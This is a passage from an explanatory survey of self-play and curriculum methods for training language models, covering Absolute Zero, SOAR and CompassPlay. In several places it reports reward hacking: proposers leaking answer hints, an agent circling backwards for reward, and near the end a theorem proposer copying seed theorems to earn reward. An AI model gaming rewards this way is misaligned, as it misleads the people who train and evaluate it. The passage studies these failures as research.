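The formula gives zero if the solver always gets the problem right or the setter cannot answer it. If the setter and solver are equally likely to answer correctly, s equals p and the formula becomes p(1 − p), which peaks at a solve rate of 50 per cent. Rutherford and colleagues used this score to choose training levels.

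But the setter may have an advantage, because it can start from the answer. For instance, it could multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. The solver would almost always fail, so the setter would win nearly every time and the solver would learn almost nothing. A correct answer from the setter shows that a problem can be solved, but not that the solver is close to solving it.

Another system, *SAGE* (2026), has four agents instead of two. It rewards its challenger when the solver fails and uses separate filters to remove bad problems. In the two-player version, the setter's own answer helps filter out bad problems, provided that the grading is reliable. Running a program gives a dependable result, but a language model judge can be wrong, as in debate. In Math-Game, the setter could therefore also win with an ambiguous question if the judge accepts the setter's reading and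 rejects the solver's.

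## Absolute Zero, a language model that writes and solves its own coding tasks

In SAGE's two-player game, the setter can win with a problem the solver has no chance of learning to solve, as long as the setter knows the answer. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, released in May 2025, gives its proposer no reward for such a problem. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to write small coding tasks and to solve them, with a Python interpreter as the verifier. They used no problems or answers from people. Zhao and colleagues doubted that experts could keep writing enough good problems as models improved, and thought that a system more intelligent than humans might learn little from human tasks.

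### One program, three kinds of task

Every task comes from a triplet of a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver gets part of the triplet and has to work out the rest. For example, this program adds up the digits of a number and doubles the result:

```
def f(n):
    return 2 * sum(int(d) for d in str(n))
```

For the input 345 it returns 24. The program can be used in three types of task:

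| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must find | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 345 | The output | 24 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 24 | An input | 345, 84, 39 and many others |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short message | The program | Any program that gives the right output for every input |

In abduction, the interpreter runs the program on the solver's input and checks that the output is 24, so the solver does not have to find the original input. In one of the paper's examples, the program searches a list of numbers for a run with a given sum. The model tried several lists before it found one that worked, and its answer counted as correct even though the list was not the original.

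In induction, the solver sees only half of the input-output pairs. Suppose it sees that 7 gives 14, 10 gives 2 and 345 gives 24, along with the message "look at the digits". The solver gets this message because infinitely many programs fit any short list of pairs. The interpreter also tests the solver's program on hidden pairs, such as 999 giving 54, so a program that only lists the three visible answers will fail.

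For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter computes the output. For induction, the proposer receives a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and the message. It therefore never has to work out an output itself, which removes one source of wrong answer keys.

### Checking and storing tasks

Each new program has to pass three checks before it can be used for training. It must run without an error and return something. It must not use any banned module, such as those for starting other processes, generating random numbers or reading the clock. It must also be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. The system tests this by running the program only twice to save computing time, so it can miss a program whose output changes only occasionally. Together, the checks form a data gate, and later experiments examined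 what happens without one.

The banned list also includes two hashing modules, hashlib and bcrypt. A hash is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so an abduction task based on one would have a correct answer that the solver could not feasibly find. Running a program shows that an answer exists but not how to find it, whereas Alice also demonstrated a way to reach the goal.

The system stores valid tasks in buffers, one for each task type. The first buffer starts with a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. Before training begins, the model writes a few hundred more. From then on, the proposer's prompt for a new deduction or abduction task contains six earlier triplets, chosen at random, and an instruction to produce something different. The system keeps valid tasks even if they earn the proposer no reward, and reuses old ones when there are too few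 new ones to fill a batch. The researchers also tried favouring recent triplets as examples, but saw signs of collapse.

### A reward for tasks that the solver sometimes gets right

To estimate the solve rate of a new task, the model attempts it eight times. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate, except that it earns nothing if all the attempts fail:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
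|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest when only one attempt in eight succeeds. Setting extremely hard tasks is still a poor strategy, because all eight attempts will usually fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The proposer's average reward is then

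(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The proposer's average reward is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. A task with p = 0.01 earns only 0.07 on average. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, whereas the score p(1 − p), which Rutherford and colleagues used to choose levels, is highest at a solve rate of one half.

Alice earned the most when Bob failed, but she had to carry out each task herself and lost reward for every step she took. Absolute Zero's proposer has neither constraint. But giving it zero reward for every failed task also has a drawback, because a task just beyond the solver's ability earns no more than a hopeless one.

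The solver scores 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong but well-formatted one. For both roles, a response with formatting errors scores −1, and a proposal that fails the checks counts as badly formatted.

One network plays both roles in all three types of task, which makes six combinations. As in SPIRAL, the training algorithm keeps a separate baseline for each combination. It calculates the advantage as

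A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same role and task type in the current batch. GRPO compares several attempts at one question, but Absolute Zero updates the solver on a single attempt per question, so it compares that attempt with others of the same kind.

### Results against models trained on human problems

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One was the ordinary base model and the other a version specialised in code. They tested both on three coding benchmarks and six in mathematics. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics averages:

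| Starting model | Further training | Human-written problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder | AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Base | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Base | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Base | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

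The coder model trained with Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best of the models trained on curated data. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the base model, and when Absolute Zero started from that model too, it scored 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero.

It also depends on the averaging, because the overall score weights coding and mathematics equally, while most rivals had trained on only one of them. Absolute Zero beat the best rival in coding by only 0.3 points, and three models trained on mathematics problems scored higher than it did in mathematics, the best of them scoring 45.8.

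The transfer from code to mathematics is more impressive. Competing models trained on code gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Absolute Zero, using only coding tasks, raised the base model's mathematics score by 10.9 points and the coder model's by 15.2. But some of the benchmarks are small. The coder model's rise from 6.7 to 20.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME is four more correct answers out of 30.

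The gains also grew with the size of the model:

| Model | Before | After | Gain | Gain in coding | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The 14B model's larger gain came entirely from mathematics, where it started slightly below the 7B model and so had more room to improve. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but on tests resembling the training tasks, the two larger models kept improving after 200 steps while the smallest levelled off.

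Llama gained much less. Training it on human-written mathematics problems worked slightly better, with a final score of 20.5. Llama also produced a few alarming passages of reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment".

### Does the proposer need training?

Absolute Zero differs from ordinary RLVR in two ways. The model practises on tasks it has written, and it learns to write better ones. To see how much the second part contributes, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method, starting from the 7B base model:

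| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Solver training only | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier triplets in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Without training for the proposer's role, the model still gained 5.6 of the 7 points gained by the full method. Leaving out the six example triplets reduced the gain by more than twice as much as leaving out proposer training. Variety among the tasks therefore seems to have mattered more than rewarding the proposer for their difficulty. Zhao and colleagues concluded that proposer training helps but may not be the most critical part for now, and suggested that the proposer and solver roles might interfere with each other.

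The proposer still changes under "solver training only", because both roles use the same network and every update to the solver also changes how the model writes tasks. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the proposer's reward. It does not show what would happen if the proposer were kept fixed.

*CompassPlay* (2026), which introduces a different reward for the proposer, includes a rerun of this comparison with the 7B coder model. The scores are averages over the last quarter of a 200-step run:

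| Training | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only, one run | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero, average of three runs | 56.9 | 47.7 |

Absolute Zero scored about 2 points higher in coding when the proposer was trained along with the solver than when only the solver was trained, and about the same in mathematics. The coding tests closely resemble the training tasks. The three Absolute Zero runs had a standard deviation of about 0.7 in coding and 1.1 in mathematics. Since there was only one solver-only run, the advantage in coding is plausible but uncertain, and the 0.3-point difference in mathematics means little. Differences on individual mathematics tests were larger, with the solver-only model about 5 points ahead on MATH500 and 6 behind on the much smaller AMC23.

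The two methods used almost the same amount of compute, 70 and 71 GPU-hours, because the solver-only run still estimated the solve rate of every proposed task. In a normal Absolute Zero run, calculating the proposer's reward takes 44 per cent of the time, nearly all of it spent on the extra solution attempts needed for these estimates. Solver-only training might therefore need much less compute without them.

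Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, concluded instead that the proposer is the critical component. They took 800 deduction tasks from different stages of an Absolute Zero run and had the trained 7B model and the original coder model attempt each task eight times. Tasks from later stages had lower solve rates and led to longer answers, so the proposer had learned to write harder tasks.

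That does not show how much the harder tasks helped. Chae and colleagues also trained a 3B model without updating it for the proposer's role, but they compared only the randomness of its outputs, not its accuracy. When they changed the 7B model's proposer reward to peak at a solve rate of 50 per cent, final accuracy fell by 2 per cent, which suggests that the details of the reward matter somewhat. The solver-only comparisons are a more direct test, and they indicate that most of the benefit comes from practising on varied tasks with reliable answers.

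Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the proposer extra rewards for complicated programs and for programs unlike the examples, but neither made a noticeable difference. They then required some new programs to build on old ones, hoping the tasks would get progressively harder. But the model often wrote programs that only returned the old program's result, so the new task was no harder.

The researchers also found that the proposer's programs sometimes contained hints for the solver. Comments could explain what a program did, and variables defined outside the function could give away the answer. Performance fell when the researchers removed either. They suggested that hints make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable, so they left both in. The solve rate therefore measures the difficulty of a task together with its hints, and may be high because the program contains the answer.

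### Whether "zero data" is accurate

Zhao and colleagues used "zero data" to mean only that no outside problems, answers or examples of reasoning entered the self-play stage. The Qwen models had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code, much of it written by people. The researchers also chose the three types of task, wrote the prompts and banned certain modules.

The results depend heavily on that earlier training. Llama gained far less than Qwen models of similar size, and the Qwen coder model overtook the Qwen base model in mathematics despite starting 3.6 points behind. Human data was therefore essential to the final scores, although the self-play stage needed no additional human data.

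Chae and colleagues compared the 3B and 7B coder models before and after self-play training. They gave each model many attempts at each problem, up to 2,048 in the AIME competitions, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew and ended slightly ahead, by a margin that was not statistically significant. On these tests, training mainly made the models more likely to find solutions that they could already find occasionally.

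Chae and colleagues also argued formally that self-play cannot produce solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. This limit is weak in practice, because a language model's output probabilities are normally small rather than exactly zero. Training can still miss a useful solution if the model produces it too rarely.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed the earlier training. It started with two networks whose parameters were random, and trained neither on human text. The generator writes programs in a minimal language designed so that every program runs. The learner receives only the programs' outputs, which are sequences of bytes, and learns to predict each byte from those before it.

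The researchers first considered rewarding the generator when its sequences were hard to predict. But a program can make any sequence hard to predict by inserting random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. Like Schmidhuber, whose early agents had the same problem with white noise, Cowsik and colleagues rewarded learning progress instead. Their reward for an output y is

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|

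Here L(y) is the learner's prediction error on y, and ∇L(y) is how that error changes with each parameter. θ_now and θ_half are the learner's parameters now and after half as many rounds of training. P scales each parameter by the step size the optimiser would use for it, and the angle brackets measure how closely the two sets of changes align.

The reward is high when y would affect the same parameters that recent learning has been changing. A sequence that the learner can already predict gives a gradient near zero. Random bytes give a large gradient, but that gradient should be mostly unrelated to the learner's long-term direction. The team chose this reward after testing several alternatives at small scale.

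They then tested the learner on real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, without training it on any of them. Its prediction error fell steadily as the computing power used for self-play increased, following the curve

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

where C is the computing power, E is the level that the error approaches, and A and α determine how fast it gets there. For most kinds of data, α was similar to the values found when models train directly on that data, although self-play leaves a higher minimum error.

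Choosing programs at random from the same language led to much slower improvement, so the generator's training mattered. By round 512 the generator had written programs that produced the Fibonacci sequence, which none of 164 million randomly chosen programs did. The learner could also pick up simple rules from examples in its input, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers. Artificial grammars designed by people prepared a model better for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

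This experiment comes much closer to using no human data than Absolute Zero does, but Cowsik and colleagues still used prediction error on web text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate. Their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, compared with billions in Absolute Zero, and they did not attempt competition mathematics. A model trained this way cannot learn facts about the world, such as the capital of France, because program outputs contain no information about which of many possible worlds is the real one. The experiment shows that self-play can teach a model general patterns from scratch, but not that Absolute Zero's results would be possible without a pretrained model.

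### One training example instead of thousands

Absolute Zero was designed to provide an unlimited supply of problems. A paper from the month before raises the question of whether RLVR needs many problems at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, repeated over and over:

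| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209, including these two | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The second of the two problems is to find the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it and had trouble only with the final cube root. The answer key gives 12.8, but the correct answer is about 12.7, which the untrained model found in 58 per cent of its attempts.

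Wang and colleagues found their examples by first training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. Careful selection was not essential, though, because training on almost any one of the problems they tried raised the MATH500 score by at least 30 points. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model seldom earned a reward. Accuracy on other problems kept improving long after the model had mastered the one it was training on.

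These results suggest that training often brings out abilities the model already has. Part of the gain came from putting answers in the required form, both with one example and with the full set. When the researchers gave no reward for correct answers and only encouraged more varied outputs, the MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and a problem designed to combine several subjects worked better still.

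If training on one problem can improve a model so much, Absolute Zero may owe part of its success to the same effect, and a large supply of tasks may be less valuable than it seems. But its ablations count against the idea that any task would do, and they show that variety helped. Training on deduction alone lowered the score by 3.5 points compared with training on all three task types, and proposing tasks without past examples lowered it by 3, even though the model still had many different problems in both cases.

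The two sets of experiments used different models and tasks, so we cannot tell from them how much variety adds beyond a single example. A direct test would train the same coder model once with Absolute Zero and once on a single one of its self-written tasks, repeated for the same number of steps. Even if the single task worked equally well at first, new tasks might become more useful later, once the model had learned all it could from that one.

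### Self-play or automatic curriculum learning?

Liu, Qi and colleagues question whether systems like Absolute Zero are self-play at all. On a slide headed "Not Real Self-Play" in their 2026 conference talk, *Position*, they point out that these systems have no zero-sum game and no Nash equilibrium of the kind Sukhbaatar and colleagues analysed for Alice and Bob. They describe the systems as closer to autonomous curriculum learning.

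The rewards in Absolute Zero are close to zero-sum. Leaving aside the penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting, the solver's average reward on a task is its solve rate, p, and the proposer's is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so one side's gain is the other's loss, except when every attempt fails and both receive nothing. This exception discourages the proposer from setting impossible tasks, which a strictly zero-sum version would reward.

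The proposer and solver also share one network, so an update that improves the solver may change the proposer too. Zhao and colleagues did not prove that training reaches an equilibrium, whereas Dennis and colleagues at least showed what an equilibrium would guarantee in PAIRED.

However, requiring self-play to be zero-sum would exclude much earlier work, including the game that gave asymmetric self-play its name. When Bob takes longer than Alice in that game, their rewards add up to −γ t_A, which depends on how long Alice takes. Both can therefore do better if she finds a shorter task. Absolute Zero qualifies under the broader definition of self-play as training with copies of oneself. It can also be called automatic curriculum learning, since the proposer selects tasks to suit the solver's current ability.

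This distinction mainly affects what to expect from longer training. When a chess program improves through self-play, its opponent improves too, but a model that gets better at solving tasks doesn't necessarily get better at proposing them. It may keep writing variations of the same few programs, especially if these still earn a reward.

The paper that accompanied the talk, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats the loop as a way to produce training data and examines whether the data keeps getting more useful. It measures usefulness by epiplexity, an estimate of how much reusable structure a model of limited size can learn from the data. Epiplexity is low for repetitive data, which contains little to learn, and for random noise, which contains nothing that can be learned. The method is roughly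 to train a model on the data and add up how much its predictions of each part improved from the first time it saw that part to the end of training.

Liu and colleagues repeated Absolute Zero's training on a small scale and found that epiplexity fluctuated widely instead of rising. The solver also got worse, and the proposer fell into repetitive patterns. Induction tasks contained considerably more learnable structure than the other two types, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that performance dropped without them.

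Chae and colleagues found that tasks became harder over time, but the two results are compatible because a model can solve harder tasks without learning anything new. For instance, multiplying longer numbers is harder, but the method is the same. Liu and colleagues made this point about curriculum learning in general, so calling Absolute Zero a curriculum does not show whether it will keep working either.

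Their results are a reason for caution about endless improvement, but they do not prove that the method must stall. They describe their experiments as diagnostic. They also acknowledge that few others have tested epiplexity, which is a new measure, and that learnable structure is not always useful for a particular task. In the pretraining experiment by Cowsik and colleagues, epiplexity rose steadily as the generator trained. That system was much smaller and differed in almost every other respect, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of its reward. But the experiment does show that a loop without a zero-sum game can produce increasingly useful data, at least for a time.

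## Rewarding the proposer for measured progress, from teacher-student curriculum learning to CompassPlay

Absolute Zero's difficulty reward does not measure how much the solver learns from a task. Two tasks with the same solve rate earn the proposer the same reward, even if one needs a new method and the other only a familiar one. The alternative, which goes back to Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal, is to reward the proposer for the solver's learning progress.

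### Robots that practise where they improve

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, applied this idea to a robot on a baby's play mat. The robot learned to predict the consequences of its actions and favoured actions where its predictions were improving. A robot rewarded for its prediction errors might keep running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce, much like the agent stuck watching white noise.

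Comparing a robot's latest errors with those of a few moments ago can give a false measure of progress, though. Suppose its average error is 0.6 when it tries to grip an object and 0.2 when it follows a moving ball with its camera. Switching from gripping to following the ball would look like progress of 0.4, although the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore divided their robot's experience into regions of similar situations and measured progress within each one. The robot started with situations that were easy to learn and gradually moved on to harder ones.

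Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, let robots choose goals instead of actions. A robot that explores actions may learn ten ways to push a ball forward, whereas one that explores goals is more likely to learn to push it in ten directions. Their method, SAGG-RIAC, favours goals in regions where the robot has been getting better at reaching them. In experiments with a many-jointed arm, a four-legged walker and an arm holding a fishing rod, choosing goals by progress worked better than choosing them at random. Held and colleagues later compared SAGG-RIAC with Goal GAN.

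### Choosing the subtask with the steepest learning curve

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, used learning progress to order a fixed list of subtasks that people had written. A program called the teacher chooses which subtask the student, a neural network, practises next. The teacher's reward is

r = x − x′

where x is the student's score on that subtask now and x′ is its score the last time it practised the same subtask. Matiisen and colleagues did not reward progress on the final, hardest task alone, because the student may score zero on it for a long time and give the teacher nothing to go on.

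The teacher chooses subtasks by how fast their scores are changing, whether up or down. Falling scores count because networks forget. While the student practises adding two-digit numbers, for example, it may get worse at adding one-digit numbers. A teacher that looked only for rising scores would then avoid one-digit addition, the subtask that needs more practice.

The team proposed four algorithms that differ mainly in how they estimate the slope of the learning curve from noisy scores. The Sampling algorithm has the fewest settings:

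1. For each subtask, keep a list of the last few changes in score.
2. Draw one change at random from each list. If a list is empty, use 1, so that the teacher tries every subtask early on.
3. Train the student on the subtask with the largest drawn change, ignoring the sign.
4. Add the new change in score to that subtask's list and drop the oldest.

Here is an example with three subtasks and the last three changes for each:

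| Subtask | Recent changes in score | Chance of being chosen next |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit addition | 0, 0, −0.08 | 22% |
| Two-digit addition | +0.10, +0.06, +0.05 | 78% |
| Three-digit addition | 0, +0.01, 0 | 0% |

The teacher chooses one-digit addition when it draws −0.08 for that task and anything but +0.10 for two-digit addition, which happens with probability 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. If it compared signed values instead of absolute values, it would never choose one-digit addition. The teacher won't choose three-digit addition until the student stops improving at two digits. Then even a change of 0.01 on three-digit addition can be the largest value drawn, and if practice produces larger gains, the teacher will choose that task more often.

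Matiisen and colleagues tested their algorithms on adding numbers of up to nine digits. Versions that ignored the sign of the measured progress reached 99 per cent accuracy in fewer steps than the best published hand-made curriculum. But when the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, a manual curriculum was hard to beat, and even choosing subtasks uniformly at random was competitive.

They also built five mazes in the video game Minecraft, from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the last maze made no progress, and one that trained on a uniform mix of the mazes learned slowly. The automatic teacher did about as well as a carefully tuned manual curriculum. But in the first maze, the agent could earn nearly the full reward by driving backwards in circles. The researchers added a penalty for moving backwards, but some runs still failed,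 and they reported only the successful ones.

*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) reported clearly faster learning on the addition task with an algorithm that accounts for how well the student has mastered each subtask. Both approaches can only arrange tasks that someone has supplied. Alice and Goal GAN could invent new tasks, but Matiisen and colleagues pointed out that nothing guaranteed these would help with the final task.

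### SOAR and the gain from a practice set

SOAR lets a language model invent the tasks and rewards it for progress on the final ones. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) wanted to help a model solve mathematics problems on which ordinary RLVR fails because the model almost never earns a reward. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, 128 attempts at each problem in several collections and kept the ones it never solved. They used half of these for training and half for testing.

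SOAR starts with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. Each round works as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers, which the program divides into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for 10 short steps of reinforcement learning.
3. Each trained copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems. The reward for a set is the average gain in accuracy over the student before this training.
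4. Every question in the set gets this reward, and a policy gradient update changes the teacher accordingly. The program then discards the trained copies.

When the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the program keeps one of the trained copies as the new student. The teacher then has to find questions that help this better student. One problem in 64 counts for 0.016, so the threshold is less than one extra correct answer per copy.

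The teacher never sees the hard problems. In early trials, Sundaram and colleagues showed it example questions, and it often copied them. It learns what to write only from its rewards, which reflect the student's results on the hard problems.

To test the questions, the team collected the sets that had led to a new student, 128 to 256 questions in all, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them together with the hard problems. They compared these questions with those from a teacher trained on Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The table gives the percentage of hard test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 32 attempts. HARP is a collection of competition problems.

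| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 32 attempts | HARP, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 0.5 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems, four times as many attempts at each | 1.4 | 12.4 | – |
| With questions from the difficulty-trained teacher | 1.0 | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| With SOAR's questions | 1.7 | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| With 6,750 human-written MATH problems | 2.7 | 22.0 | 16.2 |

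The untrained model scores above zero because 32 new attempts sometimes succeed where 128 earlier ones failed. SOAR's questions roughly doubled the MATH score compared with training on the hard problems alone, and produced most of the gain that thousands of human-written problems did. They also helped on OlympiadBench, a third collection that wasn't used to train the teacher. But the model still failed more than 98 per cent of the hard problems when given a single attempt.

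SOAR's advantage over the difficulty reward is less certain. On MATH with 32 attempts, SOAR led by 4.8 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 5.3 points for SOAR and 7.5 for the difficulty-trained teachers. Part of the spread came from one of the three difficulty-trained teachers, whose questions produced little or no progress on any collection. The difficulty reward also made the teachers' questions less varied. In a set of 128 questions, the untrained model covered an estimated 35 or so distinct topics, SOAR's teachers 32 to 35, and the difficulty-trained teachers 11.

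Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, rated the answers correct for only 33 per cent of SOAR's selected questions, compared with 55 per cent for the difficulty-trained teachers. Sundaram and colleagues concluded that varied, coherent questions matter more than correct answers for a model that is stuck. This is plausible for short training on easy questions, where a wrong answer does little harm if the student never reaches it, because the student learns little from it. However, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, so it may make the same mistakes and earn rewards for them.

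The untrained model's questions sometimes worked nearly as well as SOAR's, but less reliably. Training therefore seems to have made the teacher write useful questions more consistently, without giving it a new ability. It also did not make the teacher better at solving the hard problems itself.

SOAR's main drawback is the computing power it requires. Each run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, whereas training a student took about 100. The run with four times as many attempts at each hard problem probably used much less computing power than SOAR, so comparing the two does not show that SOAR is better for a fixed amount of computing power. *GASP* (2026) adds that a reward based on improvement can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. Matiisen and colleagues had avoided rewarding progress on the final task for much the same reason.

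### Estimating progress from two gradients

CompassPlay estimates how much a task would help the solver without training the solver on it. It compares the gradient for the proposed task with the gradient for a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should get better at.

Let θ be the solver's parameters and L_ref(θ) its average prediction error on correct solutions to the reference problems. Let g be the gradient of its prediction error on a verified solution to the proposed task. A small training step on this task, of size η, would change the parameters to θ − ηg. The usefulness of the task is the resulting fall in the reference error:

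U = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg)

Over a small enough step, any smooth function is nearly a straight slope. If g_ref is the gradient of L_ref, then

L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ L_ref(θ) − η⟨g, g_ref⟩

and so

U ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. It is positive if a step that reduces the error on the task would also reduce the error on the reference problems.

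A task can also have a large inner product simply because its own gradient is large. CompassPlay therefore divides by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

r = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the solver had only two parameters and the reference gradient was (3, 4), which has length 5:

| Task's gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
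|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | 12 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

The second task has the larger inner product, but the first has the larger cosine because its gradient points in exactly the right direction. The approximation supports using the inner product, so the reason for using the cosine is practical. With one run each, the cosine gave 58.3 per cent in coding and 48.1 per cent in mathematics, compared with 56.0 and 45.2 for the inner product.

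The coding version of CompassPlay uses Absolute Zero's training loop and changes only the proposer's reward. The new reward still depends on difficulty, because a task can earn it only if the solver gets the task right in some but not all of eight attempts. The reference set is 32 MATH problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never sees and the solver never trains on. CompassPlay recalculates the reference gradient as the solver changes, so a task that was useful early in training may earn less later.

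### Gains and costs in coding self-play

CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher than the difficulty reward in coding and 2.7 points higher in mathematics, averaged over the last quarter of three 200-step runs of each. It was ahead on all eight benchmarks. The mathematics result is less certain because CompassPlay's three runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

The gradients also take time to compute. A 200-step run took 95 GPU-hours with CompassPlay and 71 with the difficulty reward. With 69 GPU-hours each, CompassPlay was ahead by only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. With 40 GPU-hours each, it was behind in both.

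SOAR had no public code, so CompassPlay reimplemented it for the same coding setup. This version used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, about 11 times as much per step as CompassPlay. Each step required 16 short training runs but produced at most four different rewards for 256 proposed tasks, whereas CompassPlay scores each eligible task separately.

The rerun is good evidence of how much compute SOAR takes but weak evidence of how well it works. The model's accuracy fell from 47 to 42 per cent in coding and from 41 to 33 per cent in mathematics, but the team ran it only once and had to change the original method in five ways, such as using a different learning algorithm in the short training runs. Sundaram and colleagues had also trained their teachers for up to 200 steps.

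### The need for reference problems

Unlike Absolute Zero, SOAR and CompassPlay both need reference problems from outside the self-play loop. SOAR used 359 hard MATH problems with final answers, or 714 from HARP. CompassPlay used only 32 problems, but each needed a full solution.

This complicates the comparison with the difficulty reward, because CompassPlay's extra gain in mathematics may come partly from the information in its 32 worked solutions. Even one training problem can help a model a great deal, so a useful test would be to train the difficulty-reward model directly on those problems. *CompassPlay* does not report such a test.

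The reference set also determines what counts as progress. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used the same cosine to reward a model for writing software repair tasks, with a held-out set of trusted repair tasks as the reference. Their model's score on a standard repair benchmark rose from 42.6 to 50.4 per cent, but they did not test how much of this gain came from the cosine. They warned that the method may work less well if the reference tasks do not represent the work the model will do.

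The reward in Cowsik and colleagues' pretraining experiment compares each gradient with the learner's recent changes, so it needs no reference problems. But it cannot measure whether what the learner learns is useful.

### Copied theorems

The theorem-proving version of *CompassPlay* adapts Self-Guided Self-Play, in which a model writes theorems for another to prove, with the proof checker Lean as the verifier. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved, called the seed, and writes a new one. The reference gradient comes from the solver's own proof of the seed, and this gave the proposer an easy way to earn reward.

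A copy of the seed has nearly the same proof, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and their cosine is close to 1. The copy is also a valid theorem and can pass the difficulty filter if the solver fails in some of its eight attempts. In an inspection at iteration 39, 77.5 per cent of the eligible theorems written for the cosine reward differed from their seeds only in names and spacing. By iteration 75, near-copies made up 96 per cent of the eligible theorems. With the difficulty reward, that share had fallen below 1 per cent by iteration 40.

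This is reward hacking, even though every theorem passed the verifier, because Lean does not check whether a theorem is new. The estimate of progress was not exactly wrong either, since practising a copy of the seed would help the solver prove the seed. The mistakes were to measure what the solver still had to learn with a theorem it could already prove, and to show that theorem to the proposer.

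The team's remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

r = cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J)

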